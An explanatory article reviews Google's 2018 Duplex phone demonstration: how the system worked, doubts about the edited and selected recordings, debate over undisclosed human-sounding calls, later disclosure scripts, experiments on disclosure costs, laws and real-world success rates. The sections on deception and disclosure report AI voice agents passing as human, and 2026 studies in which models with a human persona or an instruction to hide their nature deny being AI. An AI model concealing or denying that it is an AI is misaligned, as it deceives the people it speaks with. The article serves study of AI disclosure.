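# Google's 2018 Duplex phone demonstration and Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's rebuttal

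## What Google demonstrated and how Duplex worked

Google Duplex is an automated system that phones businesses on a user's behalf, for example to book a table or a haircut. Google announced it on 8 May 2018 at I/O, its annual developer conference. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, played recordings of two calls, one to a hair salon and one to a restaurant. In both, the voice sounded human and even said "um", and the employees who answered apparently took it for a person.

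Critics objected that nobody had told the employees they were talking to a machine. Within three days of the demonstration, Meyer (2018) wrote of "massive ethical concerns" in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*. Later that month, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in a New York Times op-ed, "A.I. Is Harder Than You Think", that Duplex's narrow scope showed how far AI still was from handling language.

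### The two calls

The most careful transcripts of the Duplex calls come from Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025), social scientists who study talk. In *The conversational action test*, they transcribed all the calls they could find in Google's published material and timed the silences to a tenth of a second. In the salon call, a woman says hello and asks how she can help. After 0.7 seconds, Duplex answers that it is calling to book a women's haircut for a client, pauses briefly, says "um", and asks for something on 3 May.

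The South China Morning Post reported the rest of the call. The employee asked for a second, and Duplex answered "mmm-hmm", which got a laugh from the audience of 7,000. She asked what time, and Duplex said 12 p.m. The salon had no opening then, so Duplex fell back on a range of times, between 10 a.m. and 12 p.m. The two agreed on a morning slot, and Duplex confirmed the booking and notified the user. In a Scientific American podcast, Larry Greenemeier noticed one flaw in the voice, which says "10 A.M." and "12 P.M." in audibly different tones, a bit like the waiting-time announcements on a bank's phone line.

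Pichai introduced the restaurant call as one that "doesn't go as expected". Duplex asked to reserve a table for "Wednesday the seventh". After almost two seconds the employee asked, "For seven people?" Duplex replied that it was for four. She then asked when, and whether it was for today or tonight, and Duplex talked over her to say next Wednesday at 6 p.m. According to Skift's *Google Sees Robotic Restaurant Reservations in Our Future* (2018), published the day after the demonstration, she then explained that she could not take a reservation for fewer than five people, and Duplex asked follow-up questions.

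The restaurant call ended without a reservation because the restaurant didn't take reservations for parties of four. Many accounts get this wrong. Bloomberg's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded* describes the assistant "booking a hair cut and a restaurant table", and the introduction to an otherwise useful interview, Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex’s Chatter Is Not Quite Human*, makes the same mistake. This small error later led reporters to confuse two different restaurants.

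Greenemeier found this call the more impressive of the two, since the employee did not seem to be paying full attention and Duplex had to tell her three times that it wanted Wednesday. Albert and colleagues are less impressed by how Duplex handled the misunderstanding. The employee had heard a date as a number of guests, and Duplex corrected the number but did not repeat the date, so she had to ask for it again. The conversation did recover, partly because she kept asking, and by their basic criterion (both parties fix the problem and move on) the repair succeeded. But they find the same imprecision in other published fragments. When an employee asks "Sorry, what day?", Duplex gives the day and repeats the whole date as well.

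### How the 2018 system worked

Google engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) described the design in *Google Duplex*, a post on the company's research blog on the day of the conference. They explained what each part does but did not report error rates or the size of the network or its training data.

The developers' central decision was to restrict Duplex to closed domains, meaning kinds of conversation narrow enough to explore extensively in training. In 2018 these were restaurant reservations, hair appointments and questions about holiday opening hours. Leviathan and Matias state that Duplex could not carry on a general conversation. That June, a Google vice president explained the reasoning to reporters, saying that a lot can happen in a call about a reservation, "but on the other hand not that many things" (Fortune, *Data Sheet—Google's Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations*, 2018).

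A call began when a user asked the Google Assistant, the company's voice-operated helper, for an appointment. The request gave Duplex the details it needed for the conversation, such as the service wanted. Duplex then phoned the business in the background and processed each of the employee's replies in three stages.

Duplex first used speech recognition to turn the employee's words into text. This is harder on such a call than on a smart speaker, because people talk faster and less clearly to another person than to a machine, and phone lines are noisy. People also revise what they're saying mid-sentence. Leviathan and Matias quote an employee who, while listing a week's opening hours, starts to group Friday with Saturday and Sunday, then takes Sunday out.

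The text then went to a recurrent neural network, the core of the system. A recurrent network takes in a signal piece by piece and carries the result of each piece over into the next. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that the pieces are 10 or 20 milliseconds long. Besides the recognised text, Duplex's network received features of the audio, the history of the conversation and the parameters of the task. The system used all this to produce the text of a reply, which a speech synthesiser read aloud in the third stage.

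The extra inputs matter because the words alone often do not settle what the employee means. Leviathan and Matias give the example "Ok for 4", which can refer to a time or to a number of people. Suppose the user wants a table for four at six o'clock, and Duplex has just stated the size of the party. The history and the parameters then both point to four people, and the time is still open. If the user wants a table for two at four o'clock, the same words confirm the time. And if the user wants a table for two at seven, neither reading fits: the employee has misheard the number of guests or is offering another hour, and a sensible caller would check before agreeing. The clue that decides the matter may lie several sentences back, and the speech recogniser may have got that sentence wrong. (The restaurant employee who turned "the seventh" into seven people had run into much the same ambiguity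 from the other side.)

Google trained the network on a corpus of anonymised phone conversations. It trained a separate understanding model for each task, such as booking a haircut or reserving a table, but all of them could use the shared corpus. Baumann thought this was a smart strategy. Expressions like "umm" and "ahh" occur in every sort of call, so the system could learn them from far more data than any single task would provide.

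To prepare Duplex for a new domain, Google had human operators monitor it as it phoned businesses, and they could change its behaviour during a call. Leviathan and Matias compare these operators to instructors who watch a student on the job. Duplex called without supervision only after its calls reached the quality Google wanted. Each new kind of errand therefore required another round of training and more of the skilled operators' time. A large language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, can respond on almost any topic without separate training of this kind. For example, *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, uses written instructions to steer its simulated caller, including a reminder to "sound like a real person on a phone call".

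The voice, the last stage of the system, accounted for much of what struck the audience in May 2018. Duplex combined two speech engines, one that joins recorded fragments and one that generates speech with a neural network, which let it vary its intonation. Google also added disfluencies, which are hesitation sounds such as "um" and "uh". According to Leviathan and Matias, Duplex used them when it had to join very different fragments of sound or signal that it was still processing, and conversations with disfluencies sounded more familiar and natural in Google's user studies. Google also had a practical reason to make Duplex sound natural. In remarks that the technology blogger John Gruber collected that June, Scott Huffman, the Assistant's vice president of engineering, said that people had often hung up on the early, unnatural-sounding prototypes.

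Albert and colleagues found that Duplex tends to say "um" just before giving the reason for the call ("Hi. Um, I'd like to reserve a table"), as human callers often do. The engineers had not mentioned this pattern, which Albert and colleagues suggest the network may have learned from the recorded calls it trained on. Other "um"s in the Duplex recordings fit their context badly and may simply cover delays. Baumann noted that Duplex lacked the "uh-huh, uh-huh" with which a listener on the phone shows that the speaker should go on. The "mmm-hmm" that made the audience laugh was a reply to a request to wait, not a signal of this kind.

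Duplex also varied how quickly it replied. People expect an immediate response after a simple "hello?", so Duplex switched to faster but less reliable models. In extreme cases, it used a rough approximation instead of waiting for the recurrent network, usually with a more hesitant reply. Leviathan and Matias reported response times under 100 milliseconds in these situations. They also found that a longer delay could make the conversation feel more natural after a very complex sentence.

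The 100-millisecond figure probably does not describe the silence that the person on the phone heard. In one of the calls that Albert and colleagues transcribed, an employee says "hello" and Duplex says "hi" 0.7 seconds later. The first three human callers in the same article, ringing a vet and a doctor's surgery, start to speak after 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so Duplex was a little slow by human standards even in an exchange of hellos. The delay may come from the phone line, the time the system needs to detect that someone has finished speaking, or Google's editing of the recordings.

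Duplex monitored its own progress and signalled to a human operator when it detected a task it could not complete, such as an unusually complicated appointment. Lauren Goode of Wired triggered this handover in June 2018 while playing a restaurant's host. Goode asked about allergies and a high chair, Duplex got stuck on the time of the booking, and another voice took over and completed the reservation. Goode assumed that this voice was also a machine and was stunned to learn that it was a person.

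### The doubts about the recordings

Goode's mistake is also a reason to be cautious about the May recordings. Leviathan and Matias write that their examples are conversations between "a fully automatic computer system and real businesses", but a listener cannot confirm from the audio that the system was fully automatic or that the businesses were real.

On 11 May Gruber (2018) asked why Google had played recordings instead of making a live call, and where the people who had spoken with Duplex were. "It feels like a con," he wrote. But in *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice*, a Speech Technology columnist had no problem with recordings, knowing how easily live demonstrations of speech systems go wrong.

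Pichai had promised the audience a call to "a real salon". The following week, Axios reporters compared Google's recordings with their own calls to over two dozen hair salons and restaurants, some of them in Google's home town of Mountain View, as they describe in *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo*. Every business they called gave its name on answering, but the employees in Google's recordings said only "Hello, how can I help you?" and "Hi, may I help you?". Google's recordings also had no background noise, such as hair dryers or clattering plates, although Axios heard such sounds at most of the places it called. Neither employee in Google's recordings asked for a phone number or other contact details.

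Axios asked Google to name the two businesses and offered a written guarantee not to publish the names. A spokeswoman declined. Axios also asked whether Google had edited the calls, even if only to cut the second or two in which the business identifies itself. The spokeswoman declined to comment but said she would check. She had not answered more than a day after a reminder.

Editing explains the strongest of these clues. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Google had edited some of the recordings to protect the businesses' identity. Albert and colleagues, who mark a deletion where each name should come, also believe that the calls were edited before publication, possibly for privacy. The other clues are weaker. Some of the businesses that Axios called were quiet too. The restaurant took no booking, so its employee had no reason to ask for a number, and only the salon's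 failure to ask for one remains unexplained. Google's silence is harder to understand, because if it had only cut out two names, it could easily have said so. But its failure to respond is weak evidence that a call was staged.

A photograph allowed outsiders to check one Duplex call. Leviathan and Matias's post ends with a picture of Leviathan and a colleague, Matan Kalman, eating a meal that Duplex had booked. Gruber asked his Twitter followers where the two men were sitting. Within 22 minutes they had identified Hong's Gourmet, a Chinese restaurant in Saratoga, California, partly from a neighbouring sushi bar's sign reflected in the glass of a picture on the wall. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google loses some prestige over its suspect Duplex AI demo* (2018), Mashable then reached the manager, who said that Google had not told him about the test in advance. In a further call, for PhoneArena's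 *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?*, a man named Victor at the restaurant confirmed that Google had made the reservation by phone. He said Google had told him it would keep the restaurant's name private.

PhoneArena identified Hong's Gourmet as the restaurant in Pichai's recording, which is almost certainly wrong. The blog post has a separate recording for the engineers' meal, with its own caption, and the call Pichai played ended without a reservation, so it cannot have booked that meal. What the manager and Victor said is decent evidence that Google phoned a real restaurant without warning and got a table, but it is not evidence about the two businesses that the audience at I/O heard.

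In the restaurant call, Duplex asked for "next Wednesday", the seventh. The last Wednesday the seventh before the conference was 7 March 2018. If the date was genuine, Google had the recording for at least two months before Pichai played it, which left plenty of time to choose which recording to play.

The linguist Mark Liberman, who had worked on speech synthesis in industry, wrote in Language Log's *World disfluencies* that Google's examples had "no doubt" been picked to show the system at its best. A reader suspected that the woman at the salon knew she was talking to a machine and was helping it along. Liberman granted that Google's post did not rule this out, but said he would be surprised if the samples were not both genuine and "especially successful".

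That judgement has held up well. In late June Google let two groups of journalists answer live Duplex calls, and Ron Amadeo of Ars Technica found them very much like the call in a video that Google had supplied. Gruber reported that Huffman conceded on the same occasion that the I/O demonstration "maybe made it look a little too polished". The June calls showed that Google had a system that could make such calls, so outright fakery in May is unlikely, but they cannot show what Google had cut from the earlier recordings.

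Selection limits the value of the recordings more than editing does. A genuine recording of a successful call shows that the call took place, but it would sound the same if it were the only success in a hundred attempts. Ivarsson and Lindwall (2023), in *Suspicious Minds*, distinguish two senses of "understanding". In the first, a speaker shows understanding by producing a fitting next turn, as Duplex did when it said that the table was for four. In the second, understanding is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass. It concerns what would happen in circumstances that may not have come up yet, and nobody can observe it directly in a single conversation. Two good calls are evidence of understanding in the first sense. To judge the second, one would need to know about the calls that Google did not play. Leviathan and Matias say only that Duplex completed "the majority of its tasks" without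 human involvement, which could mean anything from 51 to 99 per cent.

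## Whether the people called were deceived, and what disclosure changes

### The objections and the replies

In the published recordings, Duplex makes no false statement about what it is. It tells the salon it is calling for a client, and neither employee asks whether the caller is a person. Critics in May 2018 objected to the impression the calls left. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who writes about technology, tweeted that the Assistant was "pretending to be human", and that Google had added "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person on the line while the audience cheered. "Silicon Valley is ethically lost, rudderless and has not learned a thing," she wrote. Pixel Envy's *Google Duplex and AI Ethics* set her tweet beside an article by Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch. Lomas saw no sign in Pichai's presentation that Google appreciated the ethics of software that can pass for a person, "thereby playing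 lots of real people in the process".

A speaker can deceive with true sentences by intending the listener to draw the wrong conclusion. Google denied intending this. "We're not trying to trick people," Huffman told reporters in June (Nakashima 2018, *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*, Associated Press). He played them an early prototype, in which a man's voice with a British accent filled an awkward silence with an odd "Hello". He said the success rate rose with every step towards natural speech. It may have risen because the conversation stopped feeling awkward, or because the employees who answered stopped noticing that the caller was a machine. If they stopped noticing, their false belief contributed to the success rate, whatever Google intended. We cannot separate these explanations using Huffman's account, since the voice became smoother and harder to recognise as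 a machine at the same time.

Google took more care with the Assistant on its own devices. Two days after the demonstration, BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that the company had deliberately given the Assistant no human background. When a user asks where it was born, it avoids the question or jokes that it was "born in a meeting". Users also know they are talking to software because they switched it on, whereas the employees Duplex called had no such context and Duplex did not tell them.

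A Scientific American columnist wrote in *Google's Duplex AI Scares Some People* that the people called "clearly" did not know they were talking to a machine, but Google declined to name the businesses, so reporters could not ask them. The manager of Hong's Gourmet said it had no advance notice, but that does not establish what the employee who answered believed.

*Hi there! This is, um, Skynet* (2018), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, reports that some people asked whether it was fair to use unknowing members of the public as test subjects and to record them. This objection concerns consent, and it would stand even if every employee had guessed that the caller was a machine. Google prepared Duplex by letting it phone businesses under supervision, so the employees were spending their working time helping Google develop it. The published audio contains no warning about recording,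 although Google edited some of it and may have cut one.

Meyer worried about people whom Duplex would never call. He wrote that the demonstration implied nobody could trust any longer that the voice on the phone belonged to a real person. A harmless call can add to this damage as much as a harmful one, because the damage comes from the voice being convincing. Some later evidence suggests that such doubt has become common. *RealityTest* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, asked 503 people in Britain whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a human or an AI, and 62.6% said they had, mostly in customer service. The survey covered text as well as speech and did not measure trust, so it supports Meyer's premise more than his conclusion. Callers can now also be unsure whether a human or an AI has answered. In *FEND* (2026), Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva examined 1,000 randomly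 chosen calls placed by their company's voice agents and found that another AI had answered 6.9% of them, probably in most cases a call-screening assistant on somebody's phone.

Google's main reply was that natural speech lets the person who answers talk normally instead of adapting to a machine. This has some merit, since people often have to repeat themselves to automated switchboards. But Grevatt (2018) pointed out in *Google's Duplex and Deception through Power and Dignity* that the employee never asked for a call from a computer. The call takes up the employee's time to save the user's. Google's reply also doesn't justify leaving the caller unidentified, because a system can speak naturally and still say that it is automated.

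Others said the task was harmless. The Scientific American columnist called the fear of scams "overblown", since Duplex needed separate work for each situation and could not call a dentist or an airline, let alone voters. This was a good answer about Duplex in 2018, but it does not apply to voice systems built on large language models, which do not have that restriction. It also does not answer the complaint about consent, since people may reasonably want a say in even a harmless test.

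The last defence was that Google had shown only an early version. The engineers had called transparency a key part of the service in their post of 8 May and promised to experiment with ways of providing it. Meyer still thought it deeply concerning that the company had not thought to demonstrate this along with the voice. By the summer Nick Fox, a Google vice president, partly agreed, saying, "I think at I/O we told part of a story" (Lee (2018), *Google's human-like speaking AI will soon start booking restaurant, hair salon reservations*).

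### How Google's wording changed

Google said on 10 May, two days after the demonstration, that it was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in" and would make sure the system was "appropriately identified". Some press reports overstated this commitment, as in the Irish News headline *Google’s AI phone calling software will not pretend to be human* (2018). BuzzFeed News asked whether "identified" meant that Duplex would say an AI was calling, that it might be recording, or something else. According to Montgomery, in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, Google declined to elaborate and said it did not yet know how the disclosure would sound and would have to test how people responded. Huffman had suggested "I’m the Google assistant and I’m calling for a client", which helps only people who know what the Google Assistant is.

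Google presented much plainer wording on 26 June, at a hummus restaurant in Mountain View. After saying that it wanted to make a reservation, Duplex said, "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call." In another sample it introduced itself as the Google Assistant and added that "this automated call will be recorded". Both versions kept the disfluencies. In Nakashima's transcript, an "um" comes directly after the disclosure, which makes it harder to argue that the sound's only purpose was to hide that the caller was a machine.

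An Associated Press reporter, playing a restaurant employee, then asked what would happen if the employee did not want to be recorded. Duplex answered that it would call back on an unrecorded line. Within minutes a human operator called, completed the booking and said that Duplex would not call that restaurant again. John Havens, who directed an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, an engineers' association, said that the disclosure left him "deeply encouraged", and that it would be great if such a choice became the norm. Businesses could opt out of Duplex calls, but those that did also gave up any updates Duplex would have made to their opening hours on Google Maps after checking by phone.

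By November the script had become vaguer. A VentureBeat reporter used the newly released service to book a table at Cafe Prague in San Francisco and filmed the incoming call. *Video Shows Google Duplex Making a Real Restaurant Reservation*, an article on the trade site Voicebot, gives the transcript. Duplex said that it was calling to make a reservation for a client, then "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded", and without a pause asked for a table. It no longer used the word "automated", and a human operator at Google could truthfully have said the same sentence. A restaurant employee who heard it would learn which company was calling but not whether the caller was a person, which was the one thing the critics in May had wanted Duplex to say.

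Voicebot's writer liked the new disclosure line, which sounded "less officious", but noted that it went by so quickly that people would miss the mention of recording and simply answer the question. The hostess at Cafe Prague willingly took part in the filming, so her relaxed manner on the call is poor evidence of how an unprepared employee would react.

### What disclosure costs

Google had a commercial reason to keep the disclosure brief if people treat a caller worse once they know it is a machine. Fox admitted in June that businesses had hung up on Duplex. Google published no comparison of calls with and without the disclosure, and the closest experiments involved other kinds of conversation.

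Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either a human worker or a chatbot, which either did or did not disclose what it was. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and judged it less knowledgeable and empathetic. The drop was smaller when disclosure came later or when the customer had earlier experience with AI.

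That is a very large effect, but a sales call differs from a restaurant booking, most importantly in what the person called loses by hanging up. A customer deciding whether to spend money on a stranger's offer loses nothing, while a restaurant that hangs up on Duplex loses a table's worth of business. The restaurant's employee also has little need to judge the caller's empathy or expertise before writing down a name and a time.

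Duplex directly motivated the second experiment from that year. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. About half the participants played with another person and half with a learning algorithm. Within each group, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

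People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the algorithm and 41% with humans, regardless of what they believed about their partner. Those who thought they were playing with a bot cooperated less, by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the algorithm's advantage. This prejudice was not significant in the first round but appeared in the second and third, and good behaviour by the bot did not remove it. The researchers truthfully told another 190 players that they were playing with a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human, but these players behaved much as if they had never heard the advice.

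Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues say that this set-up is far from a conversation with Duplex. The players exchanged moves without talking, and they had a reason to betray their partner in every round. A restaurant has no similar reason, because it wants the booking to succeed as much as the caller does.

They also point out that a machine cannot ask for consent to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. If people wanted the efficiency of undisclosed machines, they would have to agree to a general policy in advance, somewhat as orchestras agree to audition musicians behind a screen. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting in Nature Middle East (2019), preferred the opposite default, a right to know in most situations, and at least wherever ignorance could cause material or psychological harm. The orchestra analogy is weak because the musicians and the jury know about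 the screen, while the salon employee did not know that the caller might be a machine.

A later experiment is closer to Duplex. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2025) randomly assigned 11,000 drivers on a truck-sharing platform to different versions of a call from an automated dispatcher. The platform was in Asia, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced the probability of a response by around 11%. Interjections and filler words raised that probability by over 5.6%, lengthened the conversations by 24.9% and made drivers 10.1% more likely to say they intended to accept the order. The fillers still improved results when the chatbot also disclosed that it was one.

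This result bears on the argument about the "um". If fillers help even when the listener knows the caller is a machine, at least part of their benefit does not depend on deception, and Google's explanation becomes more believable. The result also weakens the case for not disclosing that the caller is a machine, because the drivers mostly kept responding. I would not apply the 11% to restaurants, because a driver is choosing work from a platform he already uses, while a restaurant employee is answering an unknown caller on the employer's behalf.

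### Whether models admit to being AI when asked

Google wrote Duplex's opening lines in 2018, but a system built on a large language model composes its own replies. Whether an employee gets an honest answer to "Are you a robot?" therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the instructions a company gives it. Two studies from the UK AI Security Institute measured this in 2026.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose in *Disclosure by Design* that, at a minimum, an AI system should say plainly that it is an AI whenever someone asks directly. They tested six models in text with 20 versions of the question, 35 sets of instructions and ten repetitions of each combination, for 7,000 cases per model. They also tested two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, with spoken questions in six synthetic voices. Another model graded the answers, and evasive replies counted as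 failures.

With an instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When the instructions gave the model a human name and age, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. When the instructions forbade the model to say that it was an AI, every text model disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of cases. Even with an added rule that it must always disclose when asked, the rate stayed under 25%. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI showed no consistent pattern.

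These were single, automatically generated questions in English. For *RealityTest*, the institute collected 3,152 questions from 784 people in 49 countries, who typed or spoke what they would say next in a conversation with a partner who might be a machine. Only 31% asked directly whether the partner was one. Others asked about the partner's life ("Are you married?") or requested something a machine might not manage, such as a video call, and 37% did not probe explicitly. A rule that protects only people who ask therefore leaves out many who have doubts.

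The benchmark used the direct questions to test 17 text models and six speech models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent. Disclosure ranged from 8% to 92% in text and from 10% to 57% in speech. Google's models were among the lowest in both, although the researchers did not test Duplex. The phrasing of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. When the best performers were retested with a single instruction never to admit to being an AI, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Whether a system answers honestly on the phone therefore depends heavily on the company that deploys it, which can usually get it to hide that it is an AI with a one-sentence instruction.

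### The rules in December 2026

The wording of California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001, does not cover ordinary phone calls like Duplex's, though people often cite it as the law that Duplex provoked or would have broken. The law, which took effect on 1 July 2019, defines a bot as an automated online account. It forbids using one to interact with a person in California "online", with intent to mislead that person about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote.

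The law's purpose requirement is another obstacle to applying it to Duplex. A call that only checks opening hours involves no sale. A booking may lead to one, but Duplex states its request, so it is hard to see how it deceives the employee about the content of the call. Grevatt reaches much the same conclusion and adds that an early draft of the law covered "audio communications" and would have applied to Duplex. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had objected that a blanket duty to disclose would burden legitimate speech such as poetry and political comment. Kumar and colleagues write that the California law requires automated callers to identify themselves, but that is hard to reconcile with the word "online" in the law.

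Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is much broader. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction, unless this is obvious. The duty applies in any medium and whether or not anything is being sold, so it covers a call about a table for four. The exception for obvious cases would hardly apply to a voice that passes for human. The duty applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed delaying parts of the Act, but within Article 50 it proposed extra time only for the separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

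American federal rules deal mainly with consent and the caller's identity. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need prior consent to use them when calling mobile phones and homes. A salon that takes bookings on a mobile number may fall under this rule, while a restaurant's business landline generally does not. The commission's rules also require an artificial-voice message to begin by identifying the business responsible for the call. The 2024 ruling does not require callers to disclose that the voice is AI, but the commission separately proposed such a requirement that August.

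Voicebot counted 12 states, including California, where everyone on a call must consent to a recording, and reported that Google had first planned to keep Duplex out of those states. These consent laws may explain the November 2018 script better than any rule about bots. The script, "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded," names the company and gives notice of the recording, but it doesn't say that the caller is automated. Neither the California bot law nor the federal rules required Google to disclose that.

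## How Duplex performed in real calls, 2018 to 2026

### The press tests of June 2018

Fortune reported that Google bought out two restaurants for a day, a Thai restaurant in New York and Oren's Hummus Shop in Mountain View, so that journalists could answer live Duplex calls in late June 2018. The journalists took turns playing the employee, and each one at the hummus shop had about a minute and a half, according to KQED. In Ron Amadeo's account, which Gruber quotes, a Google representative first went around the room asking for the time and party size for each booking. Somebody typed the answers into a computer, and soon the phone rang. The reporter who answered could take the conversation in any direction.

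Most of the calls went well. Some reporters tried to confuse Duplex, and Amadeo wrote that it "worked flawlessly within the very limited scope of a restaurant reservation". In Popular Science's *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service*, the reporter accepted a booking for three, said the voice sounded a little weird, and asked whether it was a human or a computer. Duplex replied that it was an automated Google service calling for a client, and continued with the reservation.

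Lauren Goode's call went worse, and a human operator had to finish it. Fortune blames her questions about allergies and a high chair, but Duplex also failed to respond when she proposed a slightly different time, as restaurants routinely do. It answered the allergy question with "OK, so, 7:30", and when Goode offered 7:45 instead, it said 7:30 again. One exchange cannot show whether Duplex missed the new time because of the allergy question or would have missed it anyway.

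Goode, a reporter who was there to test the system, mistook the operator for a machine, so restaurant employees can't be relied on to tell the difference either. Their impressions are therefore weak evidence of how many calls Duplex handled alone, and outsiders have mostly had to depend on Google for that number.

Nakashima reported Google's claim in June that Duplex could complete its three kinds of task without human intervention four times out of five. Google did not demonstrate haircut appointments to the press, however. Gruber thought this was a good success rate for a demonstration but "untenable for a shipping product", because Google would need many operators on standby for a feature that made no money. Nick Fox told the reporters that Google was "quite a long way from launch".

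### The New York Times's test and Google's figures

Google released Duplex restaurant bookings in four places in November 2018 and extended them to 43 states in March 2019, at first only for owners of its Pixel phones. The seven missing states were Kentucky, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Indiana, Texas and Nebraska, according to Fortune. A spokesperson said Google wanted to respect state and local laws. By May, only Kentucky and Louisiana were still excluded, according to Android Police (2019).

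That month reporters tried the service for several days and described the results in The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). They asked the Assistant on two Pixel phones for a dinner reservation, and it listed nearby restaurants. If a restaurant took bookings only by phone, Google offered to have Duplex call. The reporters tried more than a dozen restaurants and got four reservations. These results don't measure Duplex's success rate, because several restaurants took bookings only for parties of ten or more and would have refused a human caller too.

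All four reservations were in Albany, California. The reporters witnessed or reviewed each call and had told the restaurants about the test beforehand. Duplex made only one of the bookings by itself, at Bowl'd Korean Rice Bar. It introduced itself as Google's automated booking service and asked for a table on Tuesday the 21st. The manager, Jin Park, acted confused at several points and asked again for the date and the number of guests, and Duplex repeated them. Then he asked, "Are there any kids?"

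Asked about children, Duplex answered, "I'm actually booking on behalf of a client, so I'm not too sure." Park was especially impressed by this reply, and it is better than the one Goode got when she asked about a high chair eleven months earlier. But it would fit almost any question about the guests, including one about allergies, so it's unclear whether Duplex had recognised a question about children or only a question it couldn't answer. For Park this hardly mattered, because the answer was true and the booking went through.

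People working for Google placed the other three calls. A man with an Irish accent called Lao Thai Kitchen, and the caller ID read "Google Assistant". When asked during the call whether he was a robot, he said, "No, I'm not a robot," and laughed. Jimmy Tran, the waiter who answered, told the reporters afterwards that the voice was "perfectly human", and Google later confirmed that the caller worked in a call centre. The trade site Voicebot noted in *Google Duplex is Using Humans to Make Restaurant Reservations* (2019) that his script resembled the automated one, including the mentions of Google and of recording, but that he spoke a little faster.

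The remaining two calls went to a Tibetan restaurant, Nomad. Valerie Nygaard, a product manager for Duplex, said Google might have used a person there because it lacked signs that the restaurant took reservations. The reporters booked at Nomad again the next day, and again a person called. They concluded that Duplex "doesn't appear to learn quickly". But the second call shows only that Google did not use the first booking when choosing between a person and the machine. Google makes that choice before anyone speaks, so the call is not evidence about how Duplex handles a conversation.

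Google described part of this method to Android Authority for *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans* (2019). The system checked whether the name on the reservation looked like spam or a prank, whether the user's phone number was from outside the United States, and whether the restaurant was in a hotel. If something seemed wrong, it passed the job to a person.

The company also told the newspaper that a person started about 25% of Duplex calls, and that a person stepped in at some point in about 15% of the calls the automated system started. Duplex therefore handled about 64% of all calls alone (0.75 × 0.85), and people took part in the other 36%. Some reports left out that the 15% applied only to calls the automated system started. Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) presents both percentages as though they were shares of all calls,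 which would put the automated share at 60%.

The 85% is a more useful measure of the conversation system than the 64%, because it leaves out the calls that Google never let the machine attempt. It is only slightly better than the four out of five from June 2018, and some of that gain may come from selection, if Google now sent the awkward calls to people from the start.

The New York Times concluded that Duplex was "still largely operated by humans", and Voicebot's writer thought the test suggested roughly the reverse of Google's figures. Four bookings are too few to support either conclusion. If people start a quarter of all calls, chosen at random, they will make at least three out of four bookings about 5% of the time. But two of the calls went to the same restaurant, Nomad, and Google presumably lacked the same information about it both times. With Nomad counted once, people made two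 out of three bookings, and they would make at least two about 16% of the time.

The test is much better evidence on two narrower points. It shows that Duplex could complete a real booking that included an unexpected question, and that Google was using people to place calls that users might well have assumed were automated. Google had told reporters about its standby operators in June 2018, so Voicebot was wrong to write that Google had never indicated that humans were involved. The news in 2019 was that people started a quarter of the calls themselves. Fox said that Google was in no hurry to remove the human callers, because doing so could make the calls worse for businesses.

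Some restaurants found Duplex's calls confusing. Engadget's *Recommended Reading* summarised a report by Natt Garun of The Verge, who found that some calls looked like spam and that an immediate second call to confirm a reservation could come in a different voice and accent. Garun also found that Duplex could be more polite than a human caller.

### A million bookings and the 99% figure

Google next published figures during the pandemic, in *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*. It reported that Duplex had completed more than a million bookings since its launch and was also phoning businesses to check their opening hours and services such as takeaway. These checks had produced over three million updates to listings in Search and Maps since the start of the pandemic, when Google extended the checks to eight countries. Google also said that 99% of Duplex calls were now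 "entirely automated".

Some of the increase from 64% to 99% probably reflected better technology, since Google credited improvements in speech recognition, speech synthesis and language models. But the mix of calls had also changed. Asking when a shop closes is easier than negotiating a table, and restaurants were taking fewer bookings. If people still took part in 36% of booking calls and in no others, bookings would have to make up less than 3% of all calls for the overall rate to reach 99%. That is a small share even for a pandemic, so bookings had probably become more automated too, though Google did not say by how much.

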